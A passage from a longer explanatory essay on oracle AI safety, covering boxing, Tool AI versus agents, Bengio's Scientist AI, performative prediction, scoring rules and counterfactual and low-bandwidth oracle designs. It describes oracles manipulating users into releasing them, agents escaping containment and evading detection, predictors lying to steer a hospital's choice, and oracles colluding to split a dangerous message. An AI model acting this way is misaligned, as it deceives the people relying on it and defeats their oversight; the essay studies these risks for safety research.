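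A company that explains what its score predicts and where it set the cut-off can fairly say that a professional who uses the score has accepted those choices. SCHUFA can't say this about the banks that buy its scores, because it refused to reveal how it weighted the facts about a borrower, and a bank can't take responsibility for choices it isn't allowed to see. Calling such a score "information" hides the choices the company made.

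## Oracle AI: the argument that a system that only answers is safe

Some AI researchers worry about future systems that are far more capable than people and might pursue goals nobody intended. Developers could try to avoid this danger by building an oracle, which only answers questions. The information-only argument then becomes an argument about safety:

1. An oracle can affect the world only through its answers.
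2. People read the answers and decide whether to act on them.
3. So an oracle can do harm only if somebody decides to act on a harmful answer.
4. People won't act on harmful answers.
5. So an oracle is safe.

The first three steps are almost true by definition, but step 4 isn't, and the conclusion depends on it. If a town asks an oracle how to stop its river from flooding and the oracle proposes a dam, the town's engineers can protect the town only if they can tell whether the dam would burst.

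Oracle AI is attractive because an AI that acts by itself would need goals that closely match human values, and nobody knows how to guarantee that. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) report that some researchers see oracles as a way to postpone this problem and perhaps solve it, since people could ask an oracle how to build a safe agent.

### Locking up an oracle

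*Thinking inside the box* found considerable difficulties with oracles in 2012, among them that a very intelligent oracle could manipulate its users. In a passage that Sarma and Hay quote, the paper warns that such a system "can literally offer us the world", including an end to poverty and disease. Unselfish users would be no safer than greedy ones, because the oracle could convince them that giving it more power was the moral thing to do.

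Sarma and Hay list several proposed precautions. Operators could physically isolate the machine, run it inside a simulated world, or reset it after every question so that it can't pursue a plan over many answers. They could also accept only "yes" or "no", but each answer would still carry up to one bit of information, so 20 answers are enough to pick one dam design out of 2²⁰, or about a million.

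Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2012 paper, compared oracles with three other kinds of system in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A genie carries out one command and waits for the next. A sovereign pursues a broad goal indefinitely without waiting for commands. A tool is software that isn't designed to pursue goals at all. Bostrom's view, as summarised in Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, is that oracles are easy to isolate and people can sometimes check their answers with little effort. But an oracle might steer its users towards easy and useless questions, and whoever controls a safe oracle can still misuse it.

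### Would a tool need a box?

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, assessed the institute, a research group concerned with dangerous AI. He objected that its supporters imagined an oracle as an agent trapped in a box, with goals that its owners had to keep in check. He proposed "Tool AI" instead, which would have no such goals.

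Karnofsky's tool and an agent both first calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool displays it and explains its likely effects and the alternatives. Google Maps is a tool in this sense. It scores possible routes and shows the best one, and it has no goal that tricking the driver would serve. Karnofsky thought that almost all software could work this way, and that very advanced AI probably could too. People would still have to catch a tool's mistakes, but not lies, so step 4 would be much easier for them.

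Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that the proposal sounds simple only because it is stated in English. Google Maps can show a route by drawing a line on a map, but a machine that has planned a cure for cancer must work out how to explain its plan. It has to model the user and the world, predict how accurate the user's beliefs would be after each possible explanation, and choose an explanation on that basis. The machine is then choosing words for their effect on a person, which is already a kind of action.

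Yudkowsky also asks what the machine should aim for when it chooses what to tell the user. If it aims for good outcomes, it may tell him something false to get him to do the right thing. If it aims for his happiness, it may persuade him to take drugs. Even aiming for accurate beliefs is risky, since some predictions come true only because people believe them.

Users could ask the machine for its reasons but might not be able to follow them. The chess computer Deep Blue could justify a move only with a search tree of billions of continuations. If an oracle says that a DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, people can't check that the protein will fold as predicted, so they have to take the oracle's word for it.

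Karnofsky is right about software whose whole output a user can inspect, such as a route. Larger plans have to be summarized, and a person or program has to choose what the summary includes. A hospital manager might see only ten lines of a 10,000-step plan for halving the waiting list. If the developers trained the software on users' approval, it will tend to leave out whatever managers dislike, even though nobody designed it to deceive them. Yudkowsky accepted that Tool AI might be the right approach, but denied that it was obviously right or that it would remove the need for hard research.

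### Why people turn tools into agents

Even a safe tool helps only as long as people use it as a tool. Gwern argues that competition will push them to let it act, because human approval takes time. If software needs 60 seconds to propose a trade and a person needs another 60 to approve it, making the software 100 times faster cuts the total only from 120 seconds to 60.6. Removing the person then cuts it to 0.6. So the better the software becomes, the more its owner gains by removing the person.

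The person may also stop adding anything. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose which experiments to run and which data to study. An agent can also behave like a tool by only answering, so it should never perform worse, provided it has learnt when not to act. That is a big assumption where safety is concerned, because an agent that judges correctly 999 times in 1,000 may easily outperform a tool on average and still do something disastrous the one time it is wrong.

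*Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool's own advice might favour turning it into an agent. For example, if a company asks for the cheapest way to run its warehouse, the best plan may be to let the AI run it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, notes that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them.

Karnofsky had already heard a version of this objection, that people would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that this was a reason for security measures against people who launch unsafe agents. The objection doesn't show that tools are unsafe, but safe tools prevent few disasters if hardly anyone uses them.

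By late 2026 the leading AI systems work as agents that write and run code, operate other software and often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day. In September the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio discussed recent incidents in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*. Agents had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Millions of people use closely related models just to answer questions, so "oracle" now often describes a way of using a system rather than a type of system.

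### Scientist AI

Bengio wants to build a different kind of system from the start, one whose training is meant to make it explain the world rather than act in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this system "Scientist AI" and describes its two parts. The world model proposes theories about what caused the observed data, and the inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true.

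Suppose an engineer asks whether an old bridge can carry a 40-tonne lorry. One theory, that the steel is sound, has a probability of 80% and implies that the bridge will almost certainly hold (99%). The other, that rust has weakened it, has a probability of 20% and gives the bridge only a 30% chance. The system combines them:

0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.852

It answers 85%. A system that relied only on the likelier theory would have said 99%.

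Ordinary language models first learn to continue text as people would, including people who were lying or protecting themselves. Scientist AI would treat a sentence such as "the bridge is safe" only as evidence that somebody wrote it. Whether the bridge is safe would be a separate unknown. The writer might have written the sentence because the bridge is safe, because they wanted to sell it, or for some other reason.

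Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to act and goals. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, have very limited ways to act and have no goals. They give several reasons why goals shouldn't develop:

- Training compares the system's output with fixed data and never rewards it for an effect on the world.
- Each consistent question has one correct probability, so a perfectly trained system couldn't pick a more convenient answer.
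- The system keeps no memory from one question to the next.
- A theory with a hidden agenda takes longer to state. Every extra bit halves its initial probability, so 10 extra bits make it 1,024 times less likely.

But real training only approximates the perfect version, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that agency might still emerge in unexpected ways. They also know that even a system without goals influences people who read its answers. Precautions in the 2025 paper include asking the system about an imagined world in which its answer has no effect, and having a second copy of the system estimate whether releasing the answer would do harm.

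Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop this into a more formal design. The system, now called the Predictor, may forecast what its own answer would lead to, but its training never rewards it for those consequences. If researchers later observe them, they can add them only to the data for a future training run. Separate program code decides whether to release an answer by comparing the risks of releasing and withholding it:

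excess risk = ln(p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀))

Here p₁ is the estimated probability of harm if the system releases the answer, and p₀ is the probability if it doesn't. If p₁ is 5% and p₀ is 1%, the excess risk is about 1.65. This is above a limit of 0.69, which allows the odds of harm to at most double, so the system would give no answer.

The same paper proves an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

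chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, the researchers sort all possible Predictors by how well they fit the training data. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of fit before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof doesn't give actual values for R or C. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a major disaster would require many wrong answers that fit together, and that C is small because training never rewards the disaster.

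That reasoning is plausible, but the paper only states requirements for separating facts from people's claims in the training data, not a finished method. Its guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that somebody builds on top of the Predictor. As the 2025 paper points out, somebody could build such an agent by repeatedly asking the Predictor what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers.

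Bengio launched the organisation LawZero in June 2025 to develop this kind of AI, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. One planned use is as a guardrail that estimates the risk of another AI's actions before they happen. *AI Safety* (2026) supports this use but recommends partly independent checks alongside the Predictor. A guardrail that automatically blocks risky actions does not fit step 2 of the oracle argument, because nobody reads the estimate and decides what to do. Its output is a decision, like a recruitment system's suggestion that an employer applies automatically. That may be a good way to use a Predictor, but its safety then depends on the accuracy of the estimates and the level of risk at which it blocks actions.

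### What the safety argument covers

An oracle's answers can lead to harm in at least three ways. The oracle may choose an answer for its effect on the reader, it may give a true answer that is dangerous to have, or people may come to trust it so much that they stop checking its answers. The table compares these dangers with the one that oracles most clearly avoid, which is an AI acting without permission.

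| Danger | Does the oracle argument cover it? | Does Scientist AI address it? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI acts without permission | Yes, if the isolation works | Yes, unless someone turns it into an agent |
| It chooses an answer to influence the reader | Only if the reader notices | Yes, if the training works as intended |
| Its true answer is dangerous to have | No | Only if the guardrail withholds the answer |
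| People stop checking its answers | No | Partly, because honest mistakes remain |

The evidence suggests that readers would struggle to notice manipulation. In the persuasion experiments, people could hardly tell when a chatbot's claims were false, and those chatbots were much less capable than the oracles in this debate.

Overreliance can cancel out improvements in the oracle. An agency might ask for 1,000 plans a year, of which 10 are harmful. Its staff read every plan and catch 9 of the 10, so 1 harmful plan goes ahead. A better oracle produces only 2 harmful plans a year, but by then the staff trust it and read only 1 plan in 20. Even if they still catch nine tenths of the harmful plans they read, an average of 1.9 a year now go ahead, almost twice as many as before. Step 3 remains true because every plan still needs a signature.

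When an oracle's answer is true but dangerous, the person who is supposed to filter it may be the one who wants to do harm. A poisoner who asks for an undetectable poison won't reject a correct answer, so step 3 is still true but doesn't protect anyone.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Some answers are safe to accept from an untrusted source because they are easy to check. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but if an oracle answers 83 and 97, one multiplication confirms it. A wrong pair would fail the same check, however persuasive the oracle was.

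Mathematical proofs can work in the same way. A computer can check a proposed proof automatically, as Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*. Sarma and Hay suggest starting with oracles that handle only mathematics. They recommend combining computer algebra systems, which calculate results, with theorem provers, which verify every step of a proof from formal axioms. When they wrote, preparing a proof for a theorem prover was often harder than the mathematics itself.

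Checks that take little effort also help AI systems find new results. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) reports that generating and scoring many candidate solutions has improved bounds on problems open for decades. Most of the candidates can be wrong, because rejecting them takes almost no effort.

Checking proofs by computer largely removes two of the dangers. Flattery doesn't affect a program, and it checks the thousandth proof as thoroughly as the first. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it does, because the program will also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. The checking program could have faults too. Sarma and Hay warn that a larger AI system might exploit flaws in a mathematical oracle to deceive its users.

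Most questions have no such test. Zitnik notes that each test in biomedicine is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question. A cancer drug proposed by an oracle might need years of trials. Its advice on preventing a war would be even harder to test, because no one could observe what would have happened without it.

### True answers that are dangerous to have

A claimed weakness in an encryption method is often as easy to check as a factorisation, because an expert can try the attack and see whether it works. But being able to check the answer also makes it more dangerous, since an attacker can be sure it's right.

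A company's oracle might find a weakness in an encryption method that many banks use. The company could then let only a small team see the finding and add safeguards to stop the oracle from helping other users develop an attack.

The finding, a method of breaking encryption, is only information, and somebody would still have to decide to use it in an attack. If that were enough to make an answer safe, the company would have no reason to restrict access. OpenAI's defence in Florida, that ChatGPT's facts were available from public sources, wouldn't apply here either, because keeping a finding secret makes sense only if others don't already have it. Like Scanlon's recipe for nerve gas, the method gives people the means to do what they already want to do.

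Secrecy can also do harm, because somebody else may discover the same weakness before the banks know they need to replace the method. Engineers need much of the same information to repair a weak encryption method as criminals need to exploit it. An oracle that withholds every dangerous answer would leave those engineers without help. To answer only the engineers, it would have to know who is asking.

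## Predictions that make themselves true, and oracle designs meant to prevent them

Some answers change what they describe. If an oracle forecasts that a bank will collapse, depositors who believe the forecast withdraw their money, and a bank that loses enough deposits does collapse. A weakness in an encryption method, by contrast, exists whether or not an oracle reports it. The information-only argument treats every answer like that report, as a description of the world that people can then use well or badly. If developers reward an oracle only for accuracy, it may get more reward from answers that change the world than from answers that don't.

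### An accurate forecast that ruins a bank

Suppose an oracle publishes the chance that a bank will fail this month. If it announces less than 30%, depositors stay calm and the true chance is 4%. If it announces 30% or more, they rush to withdraw their savings and the true chance is 99%. The oracle would therefore be accurate whether it announced 4% or 99%.

To train the oracle, its developers need a way to score forecasts. A common choice is the logarithmic score. If the oracle announces a probability p and the true chance is q, its expected loss is:

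expected loss = −q × ln p − (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

A lower loss is better.

| Announced chance | True chance after the announcement | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 0.168 |
| 10% | 4% | 0.193 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.693 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.056 |

The logarithmic score is "strictly proper", meaning that an honest forecast has the best expected score as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. If the bank's chance of failing were 4% whatever the oracle announced, no other answer would have as good an expected score as 4%. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), most work on scoring rules assumes that forecasts have no such effect. The oracle's forecast does affect the bank, and an oracle that accounts for its influence can cut its expected loss by two thirds by causing the run.

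The score favors predictable outcomes, whether or not they are disasters. If a run left the bank a 10% chance of surviving, the best alarming forecast would have an expected loss of 0.325, and the calm forecast would score better. But disasters are often easier to predict than ordinary life. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the extreme case: "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one".

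The oracle's record couldn't reveal the problem, because 99 out of 100 banks it calls doomed would fail. The depositors' freedom to reject the forecast doesn't help much either. A depositor who thinks the bank is sound should still withdraw her money if she expects everyone else to do the same. Her decision is sensible rather than culpable, so under the usual legal rule it wouldn't break the causal chain between the forecast and the collapse.

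Lord Hoffmann's rule holds a careless provider of information responsible only for the consequences of the information being wrong, so it would not apply here, where the forecast was right. But a provider who knows how depositors will react can foresee the bank's collapse. The forecast's accuracy is then a poor excuse, because publishing it made it come true.

### Forecasts that change their own data

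In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is one that performs an act, such as making a promise (*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026). In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a bank charges a borrower a high interest rate because it expects him to default, and the high rate makes him more likely to default. Predictions can also defeat themselves, as when drivers avoid a road because of a forecast traffic jam.

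Machine learning normally assumes that a model's data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues instead write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people use a model with the settings θ. This gives two different standards for a good model:

- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would fit D(θ), the data that it produces itself, any better.
- A model is *performatively optimal* if its average loss on its own data is lower than any other model's average loss on *its* own data.

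The difference is easier to see with calmer depositors, who react gradually:

true chance of failure = 0.15 + 0.5 × announced chance

Suppose the oracle first announces 50%. The true chance is then 40%. If its developers retrain it on the results, it announces 40%, and the true chance falls to 35%. Further rounds lower the true chance to 32.5%, 31.25% and so on, approaching 30%. At 30% the announcement matches the true chance, so retraining changes nothing.

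Announcing 30% isn't optimal, though, if the developers score the oracle by the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Its expected loss is 0.21, compared with 0.15 for announcing 0%, even though the true chance is then 15%. The false forecast scores better because it calms depositors, which makes the outcome more certain. In this example the lie helps the bank, but it would mislead anyone who bought the bank's shares because of it.

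Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if:

ε < γ ÷ β

Here ε measures how far the data can shift when the model changes slightly, γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how quickly its slope can change. For the gradual depositors and the squared loss, ε is 0.5 and both γ and β are 2, so the condition holds, since 0.5 is less than 1. The proof also requires the loss to be smooth and strongly curved. For each of these conditions, there are counterexamples in which it fails and retraining never settles.

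The example of the nervous depositors does not meet the condition, because raising the forecast from 29.9% to 30% raises the true chance by 95 points. Retraining still settles, but the final forecast depends on the first one. An oracle that first announces 25% ends at 4%, and one that first announces 35% ends at 99%. In the traffic jam example, retraining might never settle. If drivers stay away whenever the forecast is 50% or more, and all come otherwise, the forecast alternates forever between 0% and 100%, and no forecast is accurate once drivers have heard it.

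Stable and optimal models lie close together when predictions have little influence and the loss has a suitable shape. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the two can be far apart in general, and they develop methods for finding optimal models directly. These methods suit a lender who wants to lose less money, but using them on an oracle would train it to exploit its influence.

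### When does a system gain from influencing the world?

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, offer a way to find such incentives before anyone builds the system. An influence diagram has one node for the system's decision, one for its reward and others for relevant facts about the world. Arrows show what affects what. For a system that makes a single decision, the test is:

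1. Remove the arrows that bring the system information it doesn't need for its best decision.
2. Look for a route along the remaining arrows from some fact about the world to the reward. If there is one, the system may gain from a change in that fact.
3. Look for a route from the system's decision to the same fact. If there is one, the system can also bring about the change.

For the bank oracle, the diagram contains the chain answer → depositors' behaviour → bank's fate → reward, so the oracle can influence depositors and may have an incentive to do so. Whether it has that incentive, and in which direction, depends on the numbers, which the diagram leaves out. If a run were less likely to make the bank fail, the same diagram could describe an oracle that gains by keeping depositors calm.

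Ordinary supervised training removes one of these arrows. If developers train the oracle on records of banks that failed or survived between 1950 and 2000, its answers can't affect those records, so it can't earn a better score by influencing anyone. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt and colleagues add that after training, such a system keeps acting as if its answers had no effect, even when they do. The protection disappears if the developers collect the correct answers after people have acted on the system's predictions, as they might with a service that predicts share prices online.

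Hudson describes several ways a predictor could come to exploit its influence even though nobody trained it to. It might learn to compare possible predictions by their expected scores. It might learn from historical data alone but start to exploit its influence once it knows people read its answers. Or its developers might accidentally select for influence. If a ratings firm uses ten versions of its oracle for a year and keeps the one with the smallest errors, it may keep the one that caused the most runs. Bengio and colleagues forbid this kind of selection in their design for Scientist AI.

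Language models partly fit this description because they first learn by predicting existing text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes using them purely as predictors, which would infer one observation from another. For example, a user could describe a researcher starting a project and ask the model to predict the researcher's report a year later. Hubinger's group considers this the safest known way to get slightly superhuman work out of such models, but is unsure whether "predictor" still describes a model well after companies have trained it on human ratings.

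The proposal assumes that the model makes each output the best single prediction it can, and never chooses an early output to make later ones easier. This assumption wouldn't protect the bank, because announcing 99% improves that forecast's own score. Hubinger and colleagues also warn that a model may predict what another AI would write. If it predicts that a dangerous AI will have written next year's research report, an accurate prediction of the report could be dangerous too.

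### Can a better scoring rule solve the problem?

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) investigated how far developers could avoid rewarding the wrong forecast by replacing the logarithmic score with another. They count a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster expects to happen once people have heard it. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never honest in this sense, as in the example where announcing 0% beat announcing 30%.

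For questions with two possible outcomes, the researchers found scores that make the forecaster's best forecast as close to honest as one likes, provided the forecaster's influence has a known limit. These scores are impractical because they must punish some mistakes vastly more than others. A human expert might lose millions of dollars for an error near a probability of two thirds and a few cents for the same error near one half. For three or more outcomes, they prove that no proper score can do this. Even with two outcomes, a forecaster who can choose among several honest forecasts gains by choosing the highest or the lowest.

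In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) found a simple class of scores that removes the incentive to manipulate, but the result is for a particular model of yes-or-no predictions.

Another approach is to ask what would happen under each possible decision. A hospital might ask an AI how often two treatments work before choosing one. If the announcement affects the result only through the hospital's choice, a forecast for each treatment can stay true after the hospital has read it. But the AI can now gain by steering the choice. Suppose treatment A works for 50% of patients and treatment B for 25%:

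| What the AI reports | Hospital chooses | AI's expected logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| A works for 50%, B for 25% | A | 0.693 |
| A works for 20%, B for 25% | B | 0.562 |

The AI does better by lying about A, because B's results are easier to predict. The hospital never tries A, so nobody discovers the lie. Patients get the worse treatment even though all the AI's testable forecasts were accurate.

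Hudson proposes asking two AIs and giving each its own score minus the other's. Steering the hospital towards B then gains nothing, because B is equally easy for both to predict. If one AI understates A, the other can report A honestly. The hospital, which follows the more favourable report on each treatment, then chooses A, and the honest AI gets the higher score. Hudson proves that this kind of competition removes the incentive to steer, and that among scores that don't favour some outcomes over others, only this kind can guarantee it. The proof assumes that both AIs know the true probabilities, which is a strong assumption outside textbook examples.

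### An oracle that earns rewards only for unread answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, take a different approach with what they call a counterfactual oracle. They assume the worst, namely an oracle of unlimited intelligence that would use its answers to escape if this earned it more reward. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Somebody asks a question that a machine will be able to check later, such as what profit a company will make next year.
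2. The oracle writes its answer, and nobody reads it yet.
3. A random draw decides what happens next. In a small share of cases, say 1 in 100, the system erases the answer so that nobody ever reads it.
4. After an erasure, an automatic judge with a hidden copy waits for the real result and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
5. In the other 99 cases, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the system shuts it down. Only then do people read the answer.

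The reward is therefore:

reward = E × S

Here E is 1 if the system erased the answer and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper score. Only unread answers are scored, so the best answer describes what will happen if nobody reads it. Suppose the nervous depositors' bank has a 4% chance of failing when no forecast appears. When the answer is erased, announcing 99% has an expected loss of 4.42, compared with 0.168 for announcing 4%, so the oracle no longer gains by causing a run.

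Everitt and colleagues use their diagrams to show why this works:

| Situation | Can the answer affect the world? | Can the world affect the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on old records | No | Yes |
| Scoring after people read the answer | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer read | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer erased | No | Yes |

An oracle has both the incentive and the ability to make its predictions come true only if people read the same answer they score it on. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes another way to build a counterfactual oracle, using a model of an imaginary world deliberately made different from the real one.

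The main drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 without a prediction therefore earned 7.8 after people read a prediction of 6. The prediction that would have come true after people read it was 10.5. The network learned to predict the unread cases almost perfectly, but its errors persisted in the cases people read.

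Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the question is odd because it assumes nobody will learn the answer, and whoever reads the answer knows that this is false. This is a good objection when an investor wants to know next year's profit. It is weaker when a town asks how many people a flood will kill, because the town needs to know how many would die without a warning before it decides whether to evacuate.

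Using several oracles can also undo the protection. Suppose a regulator always asks a new oracle the same question after an erasure. The original oracle then earns its reward in a world where depositors read its successor's forecast. If it predicts that the successor will announce 99%, its own best answer is 99%, and the successor can reason the same way about the oracle after it. So operators must not ask another oracle after an erasure, even if they urgently want to know the answer.

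The design also needs questions with checkable answers and a judge that nobody can manipulate. If the question is whether a drug will work, somebody has to test the drug after an erasure, without knowing whether the oracle recommended it. The proof assumes an oracle that optimizes only for its reward on the current question, and doesn't show that training would produce one.

### An oracle that picks from a short list

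In Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, people write a list of answers they consider safe, and the oracle can only pick one. They read its choice, act on it, observe what happens and give the oracle a reward, which ends the episode. The oracle must be designed to maximize only that episode's reward, because otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over many harmless answers.

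For example, an investor might list ten shares and ask which will do best this week. Ranking the shares by their results afterwards, he could use:

reward = (10 − rank of the chosen share) ÷ 9

The oracle gets a reward of 1 for choosing the best share, 0.78 for the third best and nothing for the worst. The method also works for questions that only people can judge. A foundation could ask the oracle which of fifty research projects to fund, then fund its choice and one random project from the list. The foundation would reward the oracle by how much better its choice turned out than the random one, and the staff could rely entirely on their own opinion of what counts as better.

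Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers makes it hard for the oracle to persuade people to release it, but does little to prevent self-fulfilling answers, because people still read the answer before it is scored. In the bank example, a "yes" or "no" is enough to cause or prevent a run. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives one. For example, the oracle's answer won't change which planet is nearest to Earth on a given date, but it might change which share rises fastest.

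Using several oracles also brings back the original danger. Suppose people are confident that no five-bit message can harm them, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits. They could ask two oracles for half of the answer each. This is safe if they can check each half separately before asking for the next. If they can judge only the whole answer, both oracles may gain by each supplying half of a dangerous message.

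Neither design handles questions that need free text and human judgement, such as how to prevent a war, though these are the questions for which people would most want a very intelligent adviser. An oracle limited to a short list of answers can't give a full plan, and if a counterfactual oracle's plan were erased before anyone read it, no machine could score it.

### Answering with a range

Sometimes any of several forecasts would come true if announced, so somebody has to choose among them. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks an oracle about her startup's chance of success, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. Announcing 10% would make 10% true, announcing 90% would make 90% true, and 80% would also come true, though only precariously. An oracle that picks one of these numbers makes a decision about her company that her question didn't settle. In the design by Bengio and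 colleagues, separate program code makes such choices by criteria that people can inspect, such as a preference for the forecast with less predicted harm.

Heitzig wants to remove the choice altogether by letting the oracle answer with a set of probabilities, C. Write f(C) for the true chance after the oracle has announced C. The set has to satisfy:

C = all values of f(C′), where C′ is any part of C, including no answer at all

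So each probability in the set would result from some reading of the answer, and no reading would lead to a probability outside it. Several sets may pass this test, and the oracle must report the smallest. Heitzig proves that a smallest set always exists, is never empty, and contains only one number if the forecast has no influence.

With the gradual depositors, this is easy to calculate if we also require the answer to be an unbroken range. Suppose the bank has a 20% chance of failing if the oracle stays silent. Announcing 20% would raise the chance to 25%, announcing 25% would raise it to 27.5%, and the sequence approaches 30%, the forecast that confirms itself. The answer is "20% to 30%", provided that depositors never react to a range more extremely than to the individual numbers in it.

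In the example of the nervous depositors, where the chance is 4% if the oracle gives no forecast, the smallest set contains only 4%. That is good for the bank, but the rule doesn't always favour good outcomes. In Heitzig's startup example, the chance of success is 40% if the oracle gives no forecast, and the smallest set includes 10% but neither 80% nor 90%. The founder would get a pessimistic forecast even though an optimistic one could have come true. Heitzig's alternative rule includes every self-confirming forecast and gives her "10% to 90%", which treats them all equally but tells her almost nothing. For the bank, an unbroken range under this rule would run from 4% to 99%.

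The designers who picked the rule made a choice, even though the rule leaves the oracle none. Heitzig calls choosing between the smallest set and the more inclusive one a "real modelling decision". A founder who lost her investors because of a gloomy answer could reasonably ask the designers why they preferred that rule. For forecasts about a bank, openly preferring the less harmful forecast seems better than neutrality. A neutral rule is more attractive for elections, where people disagree about which result would be harmful.

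The method also requires the oracle to estimate how people would react to every answer it might give. Developers can check only the estimate for the answer it actually gives, and Heitzig lists this as an unsolved problem.

### What the researchers tested

The proofs are about incentives, so they apply to a system that actually maximises its score. The experiments are small. Perdomo and colleagues started from real credit data but simulated how applicants would change their behaviour to get a better score. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes in 948 randomly generated worlds, and found that the best-scoring forecast was often substantially wrong. Heitzig calculated an example but didn't train an oracle.

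Hudson trained predictors in an artificial world with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. Without competition, they learned to steer the decision-maker towards predictable actions, and their forecasts for the other actions got worse. Competition prevented this and also removed manipulation that a predictor had already learned. But Hudson deliberately allowed the training to reward predictors for influencing the decision-maker, so the experiment shows that competition can work but doesn't measure how often the problem arises in ordinary training. Hudson leaves tests with real-world data to future work.

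A provider can find out whether its predictions make themselves true by withholding some of them at random, which doesn't require a new kind of oracle. A school that uses software to predict which pupils will drop out could withhold a random tenth of the predictions from teachers, much as the Dane County trial withheld risk reports from the judge. If 30% of the pupils the software classifies as high-risk drop out when teachers see the prediction, and 20% do when they don't, showing the prediction raises the dropout rate by 10 percentage points. A provider that only compared its predictions with the results would find that its prediction of 30% was accurate and conclude that the software was working well.
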